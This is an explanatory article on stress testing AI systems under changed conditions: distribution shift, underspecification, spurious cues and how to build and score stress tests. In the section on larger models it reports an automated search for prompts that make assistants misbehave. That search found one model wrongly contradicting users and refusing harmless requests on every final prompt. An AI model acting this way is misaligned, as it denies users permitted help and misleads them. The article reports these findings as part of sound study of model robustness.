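# Stress testing AI systems under changed and unfamiliar conditions, and how much testing the stakes demand

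## What is being tested when an AI system is put under changed or unfamiliar conditions?

Stress testing an AI system means changing the conditions around it on purpose and checking whether it still does what its users need. Engineers do this because most AI systems are trained on one body of data and then used in conditions that differ from it. A warehouse robot, for example, might look at shelves through a camera, pick parcels and drive them to a packing bench. Its makers trained it on pictures from one building. Since then, an electrician has installed whiter lamps, and a forklift has knocked the camera mount two degrees to the left. The floor by the loading door gets slippery when it rains. A new supplier ships in shiny plastic bags instead of cartons. The new shift manager types "grab the blue ones for Leeds" where the old one typed an order number, and the stock database the robot uses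 now returns dates with the day before the month.

Any of these can make the robot fail, and the test it passed before leaving the factory covers none of them. In that ordinary test, developers set aside part of their data before training and score the finished model on that part. As Lohn pointed out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), the set-aside part is almost always drawn at random from the same pool as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a pass as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future data from the same source.

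A stress test checks whether a system behaves as required across a wider range of conditions than an ordinary test covers. Testers write down a behaviour the system must show, such as "picks the right parcel with one lamp out", and then build inputs that could prove the statement false. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes what happened without such a test. A company training a roadside detector for self-driving cars added synthetic images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

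The gap between the engine's images and the real road is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system learned from and those it meets in use. Inputs from the training conditions are in-distribution, and inputs from other conditions are out-of-distribution. A perturbation is one specific, controlled change, such as dimming the lamps by half.

The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For driverless cars, this is becoming a legal matter. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the earlier draft by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer would have to declare: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed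 limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. In aviation, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), has applicants describe the range for the whole system and, in finer detail, for the machine-learning part, because the finer description determines which data the developers collect. EASA then wants robustness testing as part of the evidence that the system works safely within the declared domain.

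An AI system's operating domain often has different limits from its training data. A wet floor is well inside the warehouse robot's operating domain, but its training data may not include one. The terminology makes this difference easy to miss, because a draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, classifies conditions by the intended domain instead of the training data. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German of Germany. Background chatter and rare English loanwords fall inside the domain, and Austrian German falls outside. A tester has reasons to test both inside and outside the domain, but a failure on loanwords means the system doesn't do what it was meant to do, while a failure on Austrian German may only be a limitation that buyers should know about.

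### Three ways the data can shift

Let x stand for everything the system receives and y for the right answer. P(x, y) is then the probability of meeting that input together with that answer, and it splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer given input x. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes each main kind of shift as a change in one factor while the other stays the same.

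| Name | What changes | What stays the same | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the inputs | P(y given x) | New lamps tint every picture; the right grip for each parcel is what it was |
| Label shift | P(y), the mix of outcomes | P(x given y) | Soft bags go from a tenth of parcels to half; each bag looks as bags always did |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the link between input and right answer | Often P(x) | A new rule sends battery parcels to another bench; the same picture now has a different right answer |

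Label shift is the easiest to test for. Suppose the robot handles 99% of cartons correctly and 80% of soft bags. With nine cartons to every bag, its overall score is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 80, or 97.1%. When bags make up half the parcels, the score drops to 89.5%, even though the robot's accuracy on each kind of parcel is unchanged. A tester who kept separate scores for cartons and bags could have calculated the drop without running another test.

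A similar trick sometimes works for covariate shift. If dim pictures made up 2% of the training data and make up 40% of what the camera now takes, the tester can count each dim picture in the old test set twenty times and scale the others down to match. In general, an input's weight is its probability in use divided by its probability in training. The estimate will be unreliable if it depends on only a few dim pictures. If there were no dim pictures at all, the denominator is zero and no weighting can help, so someone has to take new pictures.

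Under concept shift the old answers are wrong, so testing with new pictures alone isn't enough. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the pictures of cats and dogs don't change, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nothing in the pictures could reveal the shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside anything the system learned from. No system can therefore be robust to everything, and each stress test has to assume that something stays the same.

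Whether the rule change is a fair test of a robot depends on what its input x includes. If the battery rule is only in the manager's head, the change is a concept shift, and a robot trained on the old rule will get it wrong. If the manager types the rule into the order, x itself has changed, and a robot that takes written instructions at least has the information it needs.

Real changes seldom happen one at a time or overnight. The textbook mentions traffic camera lenses that wear so slowly that no shift is noticeable on any single day. It also describes shifts that the system itself causes. If a lender's model favours applicants who wear Oxford shoes, many more applicants will soon wear them without being any more likely to repay.

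### Changed parameters and unfamiliar environments

Changed parameters are known properties of a system's conditions that testers set to new values. For example, a tester can set floor friction to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.2, and note where a robot starts to skid. Other parameters, such as date format, have a short list of options instead of a scale. ISO/IEC recommends finding parameters from the top down, starting with the intended domain and dividing it into parts. A car's surroundings, for instance, might be divided into weather, lighting and road condition.

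Even here, six parameters with five values each make 15,625 combinations, before anyone repeats a run. The draft standard limits testing to "meaningful combinations", and EASA notes that the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, which removes some combinations that never occur. The work is still mostly a matter of time and money. Lohn similarly argues that where people understand the range of inputs and environments well, gathering enough test cases may be arduous but is conceptually simple.

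An unfamiliar environment is a situation that nobody listed, such as a school tour carrying foil balloons down the aisle where a robot is working. Once the example is written down, it no longer qualifies, because the next test team will add balloons to the list. Testers have no parameter to vary, and because nobody knows how often such situations occur, nobody knows how much weight a failure should carry. It is also unclear whether the robot should stop, back away or continue slowly. People can usually agree beforehand on the right behaviour when friction changes, but they may still be arguing about the balloons afterwards.

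This problem is worse for learned systems than for ordinary software. Lohn compares two automatic braking systems. In the conventional one, a designer decides how the car should respond to each radar and speed reading and writes those decisions into code, which other people can review before the car goes on sale. In the learned one, nobody has made those decisions explicitly. The system produces its response from its sensor readings on the road, after testing has ended.

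One partial substitute is the bottom-up process described in ISO/IEC's draft, in which developers collect failures from the field and look for kinds of perturbation that nobody had thought of. This works only after something has failed. Another is to take the robot to a building its developers have never visited and count the errors. This does test an unfamiliar environment and is worth running, but results from one building give little idea of how the robot would do in the next.

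### Robust in what, and to what?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no metrics or thresholds. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the word "robustness" means little until someone specifies what must be robust and what it must be robust to.

The first blank is the aspect of performance that has to hold. In dim light, the warehouse robot might slow to half speed but still pick every parcel correctly, in which case its accuracy is robust to dim light but its throughput isn't. Which aspect matters depends on the job. For a filter that keeps harmful videos away from children, it is better to block some harmless videos than to let harmful ones through. Similarly, a shop may accept false alarms if the system catches most shoplifters.

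A robustness claim must also specify which changes the system has to withstand. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers. One detects kidney cancer on tissue slides, and researchers tested it on images that algorithms had altered to fool it. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams compared the same accuracy measure before and after the change and called the result robustness, but neither result can substitute for the other.

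Testers also need to decide how much loss of performance is tolerable. Tamponi and colleagues would allow less where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. ISO/IEC's draft has testers set the limit before the test, so that no one can choose it to suit the result. A usable claim might then be "at least 95% correct picks at any light level between 100 and 1,000 lux". That is much narrower than the draft's own definition, under which a robust system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". The example of the swapped cats and dogs already rules that out. The framework in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses the more modest phrase "under a variety of circumstances", so readers can at least ask which circumstances are meant.

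A system sometimes has to change its output to maintain its performance. The robot should grip the parcel the same way under dimmer lamps, but it should brake earlier on a wet floor, where braking exactly as it did on a dry floor would be a failure.

The changes considered here are natural ones, such as bad weather, worn parts or a new supplier, which arise without anyone trying to make the system fail. An attacker, by contrast, searches for the input most likely to cause an error, and so can repeatedly exploit a weakness that would almost never matter by chance.

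Resilience is a property of the whole system, including its safeguards and the people around it. If low winter sun blinds the robot's camera, and the robot stops, calls a worker and restarts once someone has pulled the blind, the warehouse is resilient even though the robot's vision is not robust to glare. NIST's definition of resilience includes withstanding unexpected events and, where necessary, degrading "safely and gracefully". The terms overlap in practice. ISO/IEC's draft, for example, would count a handover to a human operator as robustness by organisational means. Keeping the terms separate avoids crediting the camera with the worker's intervention.

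A system is brittle if it performs well within familiar bounds but its performance falls sharply outside them. Lohn disputed the common claim that AI is brittle, arguing that the neural networks of 2020 failed far too often within their bounds to meet the standards for critical systems, and that their performance outside those bounds declined gradually, sometimes at about the same rate as human performance. Testers can find out whether a given system is brittle by increasing the perturbation in steps and measuring how performance declines. Models with the same ordinary test score can decline quite differently, a problem that D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

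### The same error rate, different harm

Suppose a photo sorter and an emergency braking system each get one case in a thousand wrong. Someone with 5,000 holiday pictures will have five in the wrong album, and will either move them or never notice. If the braking system is in 200,000 cars and each car meets one real emergency a year, the system will fail to brake in 200 emergencies a year, and in most of them the driver will have no time to brake instead.

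Two products can have the same error rate but differ in criticality, which is how much harm a failure could do, given how often the situation arises and whether anyone can step in. Safety rules turn judgements of this kind into formal safety levels. Criticality depends on how a model is used, so the same image-recognition network could be more critical in one product than in the other. It can even vary within one machine. A warehouse robot that mistakes one parcel for another sends a customer the wrong kettle, but if it mistakes a crouching worker for a parcel, it can injure the worker.

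## Why can a system pass its ordinary tests and fail when conditions change?

A robot that mistakes a crouching worker for a parcel may have scored close to 100% on its ordinary test. Perhaps nobody in the test pictures was crouching, in which case the developers need more varied pictures. But systems also fail on things that appeared in their training data thousands of times, because they learned to recognise them by the wrong feature. An ordinary test rarely reveals this, because an accidental pattern in the training examples usually appears in the test examples too.

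A system can come to rely on the wrong feature in two ways. Sometimes a system that uses the feature scores higher on the training data than one that doesn't. In other cases a good rule and a bad rule score the same, and the system learns one or the other by chance.

### When the wrong feature earns a higher score

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before a surgeon removes it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) reports a test of a melanoma classifier, approved in Europe as a medical device, on photographs of 130 moles with and without such ink. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity, the share of harmless moles it cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the classifier flagged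 only 3 harmless moles. That is also well below 17, so something else around the moles was probably misleading it too. The ink didn't cause the classifier to miss any melanomas; it caught 22 of the 23 without ink and all 23 with it.

Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink appeared mostly beside melanomas in the classifier's roughly 120,000 training images. If so, the ink was a useful cue. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a doctor who marks a mole may know things the picture doesn't show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would do worse on the ordinary test. The cue is worthless in practice, because the classifier is supposed to help the doctor decide which moles to mark. Researchers call the link between ink and cancer a spurious correlation, and they call reliance on such links shortcut learning.

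Training data usually include some exceptions, such as a melanoma without ink, but these often don't correct the error because the network more or less memorises them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes this in a network trained on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The network uses the background to classify the typical pictures and fits the exceptions one by one. By the end of training, its errors no longer show which pictures it handles in which way. Memorising doesn't help with new pictures, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 57.3%. Kumar could find the exceptions by applying the same perturbation to every training picture, because the network's answers flipped far more often on the ones it had fitted individually. Using these exceptions to rebalance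 the training data raised the worst-combination accuracy to 80.8%.

Language models pick up misleading cues from text in the same way. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of training data in which 90% of the correct answers include an irrelevant date. A model may learn to associate dates with correct answers and start inserting them where nobody wants them. Commercial products have shown similar failures. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for this stage, each meant to teach one behaviour, and each dataset also has habits of phrasing and layout that the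 model can wrongly learn as cues.

To find more such cases, Murray and colleagues built a program that searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. Of the 75 final prompts for each model, 52% made Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradict the user, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the program deliberately searched for failures, these rates don't measure how often ordinary users run into the problem. Most of the failures persisted when the prompts were rephrased, so they weren't accidents of wording.

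### When the data leave the choice open

Suppose the warehouse robot has to send fragile parcels to a bench for hand packing. In its training pictures, every fragile parcel has a printed wineglass symbol and red tape, while every sturdy parcel has brown tape and no symbol. One model learns to look for the symbol and another for red tape. Both get 100% on the training pictures and on the ordinary test.

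Then the red tape runs short and the packers start using whichever roll is nearest.

| Parcel | Right answer | Share in training and ordinary test | Share after the change | Symbol model | Tape model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol, red tape | Fragile | 50% | 25% | Right | Right |
| Symbol, brown tape | Fragile | 0% | 25% | Right | Wrong |
| No symbol, red tape | Sturdy | 0% | 25% | Right | Wrong |
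| No symbol, brown tape | Sturdy | 50% | 25% | Right | Right |

The symbol model still gets everything right, but the tape model is now right half the time, which is no better than chance.

A bigger or reweighted ordinary test would not have helped, because the pool contains no fragile parcel in brown tape and no sturdy one in red. Even a stress test can miss the problem if it changes the wrong thing. Both models may still score 100% under slightly dimmer lamps, for example. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found this problem with mammograms in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026). They trained classifiers on images from one scanner. The usual stress tests, which change brightness, contrast and sharpness, suggested that performance would barely drop on images from other scanners, but it dropped substantially.

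A small change turns this example into the ink-mark case. If the symbol is smudged on one fragile parcel in twenty, the symbol model classifies those parcels as sturdy and scores 97.5% on the ordinary test, while the tape model still scores 100%. Anyone who chooses by score will therefore pick the tape model, which will fail when conditions change.

The robot needs a different fix in each case. If relying on the tape makes a model more accurate on the training data, retraining on that data will keep producing models that rely on it, so the developers have to change the data. If a model can be just as accurate without relying on the tape, some training runs may already have produced such a model, and a stress test with mismatched tape can identify it.

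### The founding study of underspecification

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests. Statisticians had long known that a problem can have many equally good solutions, and the 2020 study showed how differently those solutions can behave when conditions change.

Its simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of

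β − 1/D

and the early case counts reveal only this difference. If it is 0.2, then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Carry the standard equations forward, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, against under 5% in the second. In the study's own simulations, forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

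A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many variants in a person's DNA. Some variants nearly always occur together, so either can stand in for the other. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which variant represented each cluster. The predictors performed similarly on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The predictor that used a standard tool to choose its variants did slightly better than the others on the British group but no better on the non-British group.

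The researchers trained each neural network many times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same on ordinary tests, then ran stress tests that scored subgroups separately, shifted the whole test set or altered individual examples. The image tests used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one first trained on about 300 million pictures. Both had to name the objects in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

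| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

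The scores of the fifty copies of ResNet-50 varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on the ordinary test, and a copy's ordinary score barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Underspecification explains only part of the failure. All fifty copies fell from about 76% to around 20%, so most of the drop was unrelated to the seed. The seed only affected whether a copy scored nearer 17% or 22%. On brightened pictures, the seed made little difference.

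The study included ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. There were only 287 pictures from the new camera, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, and scores vary more in small samples, but chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared how well two copies' predicted risks matched the true frequency of disease. The two copies were nearly identical on four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. If a clinic referred everyone above a fixed predicted risk, the choice of copy could change who saw a specialist.

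Underspecification and misleading cues can also occur together. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how much each version relied on the gender balance of professions instead of the grammar of the sentence. The correlation between a version's gender leanings and US employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Every version had access to the cue, and the random seed affected how much each one used it.

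Later work has found the same pattern in speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech model to 460 hours of clear recordings six times, each with a different random seed. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed that scored best on the original source did worst on Common Voice. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that changing the seed left ordinary accuracy unchanged but often moved accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%.

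### The case for trusting the ordinary score

Ordinary scores can still be a good guide to performance under changed conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a fresh collection of similar photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on later years and scored on their worst region, the figure was 98.4%.

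The models did lose accuracy on the new data, but they lost it predictably. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why. Suppose a shift multiplies the strength of the useful signal by α and the noise by γ. Then, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy drops to about 76%, one with 95% to about 87%, and one with 99% to about 95%. All of them lose, and the order stays the same.

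The formula also allows the shift to push the inputs in a further direction, provided that direction is unrelated to the models. An input such as a photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and a random push among so many barely changes the features that any one model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues also worked out what happens when the push is aimed at a particular model. That model's error roughly tripled, while the error of an equally accurate model with a different seed hardly changed. A shortage of red tape affects the one feature the tape model uses, even though nobody aimed the shortage at that model.

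The two findings are also statistically compatible, because Miller and colleagues compared very different models, from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues compared near-identical copies. If every model's shifted accuracy falls about 1 point, at random, off the line relating it to ordinary accuracy, the line explains 99.6% of the variance among models whose predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points. It explains only about 1% among copies whose predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The ordinary score therefore helps a buyer choose between a 70% model and a 90% model, but not between two models that both score 90%.

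On some shifts, though, ordinary accuracy doesn't reliably predict accuracy under the shift, even across very different models. Miller and colleagues' clearest exception was Camelyon17, a test in which models look for breast cancer in tissue slides from a hospital absent from their training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on this test. The scatter remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so the random seed can't be its only cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can make the relation negative, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse under changed conditions.

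A strong overall correlation between accuracy on ordinary tests and accuracy under changed conditions can also hide large groups of cases where the relationship reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones and tested them at another hospital system. Across all 71,433 test images from that system, the correlation was 0.86. But the researchers could select 55,000 of those images on which it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on ordinary tests tended to do worse on these images.

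Salaudeen and colleagues chose those 55,000 images because the correlation was negative there, which is a reason to be suspicious of the result. Their checks address part of this concern. The pattern held for models that weren't used in the selection, and it did not appear in random subsets or in the most difficult images. In PACS, a set of photographs and drawings, they could find a subset of only 250 images out of 3,929, so the method doesn't find large subsets in every dataset. A hospital still couldn't tell in advance whether its own patients resembled such a subset. In the published abstract, they write that the line "can be" an artefact of averaging, and the evidence supports that limited claim.

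Methods for estimating accuracy in new conditions without labelled examples can also fail because of misleading cues. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on subgroups where a strong spurious correlation links some attribute to the answer, but work reasonably well on subgroups without such a link.

### Have larger models and more data narrowed the problem?

Larger models have helped with average performance. BiT, the larger model in D'Amour and colleagues' study, was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every kind of damaged picture. But its copies still disagreed with one another, and on pictures with changed contrast they varied more than ResNet-50's copies did (1.9 points against 0.8).

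Some recent evidence on language models is encouraging. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty training runs across five model sizes and found that the random seed made little difference to the course of training, except in a few outlier runs. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next word. The models become more similar early in training and then diverge. Larger models later become more similar again, but small ones never do. Agreement is strongest for common words and weakest for rare ones, so scale may help least with the inputs most likely to cause surprises.

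More data helps if it supplies the missing combinations. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 460 to 960 hours of speech by adding more varied recordings, the seed mattered much less. At 460 hours, it had affected the gaps between groups of speakers more than a major design setting did on 23 of 30 measures, but at 960 hours it did so on only 6. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech, however, had increased the differences between seeds. This suggests that variety matters more than volume, although the researchers had too few runs to separate the two properly. A model with a decoder four times as large still varied far more on Common Voice than on the ordinary test, with spreads of 2.66 and 0.06 points.

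Miller and colleagues had found something similar with images. Training first on ImageNet changed the relation between accuracy under ordinary conditions and accuracy under changed ones for wildlife camera photos, but not for satellite images. They guess that ImageNet's many camera angles help a model handle a new wildlife camera, while satellite images are always taken from straight above.

Making a model larger without giving it more varied training data has helped less reliably. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers consistently make poor use of extra capacity when conditions change. Generative classifiers, which model what the inputs in each category look like, improved with size on satellite images and online comments. But on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, a small generative classifier outperformed one 5.5 times its size.

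In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues trained language models of up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. One model scored 86.0% on one collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After accounting for accuracy on the ordinary test, they found that success on one of these collections didn't reliably predict success on another, with no clear improvement in larger models. They used older models and at most 128 training examples per run, so the result may not apply to today's leading systems.

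Among the assistants that Murray and colleagues searched, the stronger model wasn't consistently the safer one. The search for wrongful refusals ended with 75 prompts, and Haiku 4.5 refused a harmless request on all of them, against 1% for Opus 4.5, the top model in the same family. But in the search for replies that stick to the task and ignore a user's distress or other needs, Opus 4.5 did worse (39% against 12%). The parcel example suggests why developers can't rely on size alone. If red tape and fragility always go together in the data, the data give a larger model no more evidence than a small one that the tape is irrelevant. The larger model may have learned from other training data what a wineglass symbol means, which would help, but its developers can only find out whether it uses that knowledge by testing it on a fragile parcel in brown tape.

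## How is a stress test built, and what does its result show?

A fragile parcel in brown tape is a good test case, but developers will only think of it if they already suspect that the tape matters. A full stress test starts before any cases are chosen, with a list of whatever could differ between the training pictures and the conditions at work. For the warehouse robot, suppose the testers choose six factors: lamp brightness, lamp colour, camera tilt, floor friction, packaging and the wording of orders.

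Each factor needs a range and steps within it. If light meters in customers' warehouses read from 100 to 1,000 lux, the test should cover at least that range. Steps are hard to compare across factors because nobody knows how many degrees of camera tilt are as bad as a wet floor. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) dealt with this in a test of simulated robot arms by measuring each physical factor on its own scale. For the arm's starting position, they used the spacing between starting positions in the original test. For faults in carrying out commands, they measured how far the arm strayed and set the three severity levels to put it about 10, 20 and 40 mm off course. Wording has no such scale, so although the mildest level changes an instruction's vocabulary and the harshest also restructures its sentences, there is no way to tell whether the harshest is worse than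 pushing the arm 40 mm off course.

Next, the testers alter their test cases while making sure they still know the right answer. A fragile parcel is still fragile under a dim lamp, but if the picture is too dark for a person to find the wineglass symbol, testers learn little about the robot from a wrong answer. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for models that answer questions about photographs. Its program adds typing errors and stray spaces to the questions, but it never edits question words, negations, digits or any word shorter than four letters. Two people read 300 of the altered questions and found the meaning intact in all of them.

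An alteration can leave the input unchanged, for example when a program that adds typing errors happens to pick no word in a short question. Wan and Wang's design had 661,500 entries per model but only 384,069 distinct inputs. Reporting the larger number would overstate the amount of testing by more than 70%.

The robot then handles the original and the altered version of each case, with everything else identical. If it drops a parcel in both dim and normal light, the dim light didn't cause the failure. Sawada and Kasahara matched 400 starting situations this way. Each robot faced every situation under six separate changes and then under all six at once, at three severity levels, for a total of 8,400 runs per robot. Repeating some runs with nothing changed also helps, because a system may fail by chance. When Wan and Wang reran the failed runs of two of their models, about 90% failed again,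 while fewer than 1% of comparable successful runs failed when repeated.

Finally, the testers report the loss for each factor and for the worst condition they found. The warehouse manager could not tell from a single overall figure whether to buy brighter lamps or a firmer camera mount.

### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stress tests by what they compare. A subgroup test, which they call a stratified evaluation, splits an existing test set by some feature and scores each part separately. It takes little work, because testers don't need new pictures and only have to record which parcels are cartons and which are soft bags. It can't produce a score for a group that isn't in the test set, so it would have missed the fragile parcels in brown tape.

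A shifted-data test compares a system's average performance on the old test set and on a new one that differs in a stated way. Testers can make the new set by transforming the old one, say by darkening every picture, or they can collect fresh pictures with a different camera or in another building. Fresh pictures are more realistic, but they usually differ in several ways at once. Testers may find that accuracy fell from 97% to 85% in the second building but not know whether the lamps or the shelves caused the drop.

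In a matched-pair test, or contrastive evaluation, the tester compares a system's outputs on two or more versions of the same case. For example, a parcel-sorting robot that should ignore tape colour has a fault if it sends a parcel to a different bench when only the tape colour changes. The tester can find this fault without knowing which bench is right, but a robot that sends the parcel to the wrong bench both times will pass.

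The tester can use the same darkened pictures for all three types of test. Averaging the results over the whole set gives a shifted-data test, comparing them picture by picture gives a matched-pair test, and scoring soft bags separately gives a subgroup test.

### Scoring the results

Suppose the robot handles 1,000 parcels under normal lamps and the same 1,000 under dim ones. The relative loss is the share of the original score that disappears:

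relative loss = 100(C − P)/C

where C is the score without the perturbation and P is the score with it.

| Parcels | Correct under normal lamps | Correct under dim lamps | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cartons | 891 (99%) | 882 (98%) | 1.0% |
| 100 soft bags | 90 (90%) | 50 (50%) | 44.4% |
| All 1,000 | 981 (98.1%) | 932 (93.2%) | 5.0% |

A manager who reads only the bottom row might accept a 5% loss, although the robot now mishandles half of all soft bags. The worst-subgroup score, here 50%, shows this problem, but it depends on how the testers group the parcels. If they had split them by weight, with cartons and bags in both halves, neither half would have looked alarming.

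Relative loss can mislead in other ways. The relative loss on cartons was only 1.0%, but the number of mishandled cartons doubled from 9 to 18, which matters if each mistake is expensive. And a poor robot that drops from 60% to 57% has the same 5% relative loss as this one. Readers therefore need C and P as well as the relative loss.

Another measure is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in all k tries. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90% of its picks, and the testers have it pick each parcel five times. If every pick has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the robot will succeed all five times with 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of parcels. If instead it always succeeds with nine parcels in ten and always fails with the tenth, it will succeed all five times with 90% of them. The average success rate is the same, but in the second case the testers have a specific set of parcels to investigate.

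Wan and Wang's results show that a low average failure rate can hide failures spread across many questions. They applied five kinds of image damage and five kinds of text error, each at four strengths, to 1,500 questions about photographs, which gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one image change with one text change. For two small open models from the Qwen family, they looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, but 26–29% of the questions failed at least one combination. Some of these failures were grading errors, since the researchers' re-check of the most fragile failures confirmed only 80–89% of them. Even so, passing all 40 single-change tests was poor evidence that the model would answer a question correctly under every combination.

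### Single changes and combinations

The simplest plan is to vary one factor at a time and leave the others at their normal settings. With six factors at five levels each, this takes one normal run and four more per factor, or 25 runs for each parcel. The results show which factor hurts the robot's performance and whether the robot is brittle, but not how it handles combined changes, such as dim lamps and a wet floor.

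Testers can't work out the combined result from the single scores alone. Suppose dim lamps make the robot fail on two parcels out of eight, and a tilted camera also makes it fail on two. The robot passes both tests on six parcels if the same two fail each time, but on only four if the failures don't overlap. Multiplying the two scores (0.75 × 0.75) gives an estimate of 4.5 parcels out of eight, which is wrong in both cases.

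A tester who knows which parcels failed under each separate change still can't be sure which will fail when the changes are combined. A parcel that passed both tests may fail when the changes occur together, which Sawada and Kasahara call an emergent failure. They also found compensated successes, in which the robot fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all of them together. For example, a tilted camera might keep the glare of a new lamp out of the picture. These two effects can cancel out in the average. In one condition, the rates of emergent failures and compensated successes were not statistically distinguishable, yet the combined run contradicted the single runs for 29.0% of starting situations. The highest such share in any condition was 34.5%.

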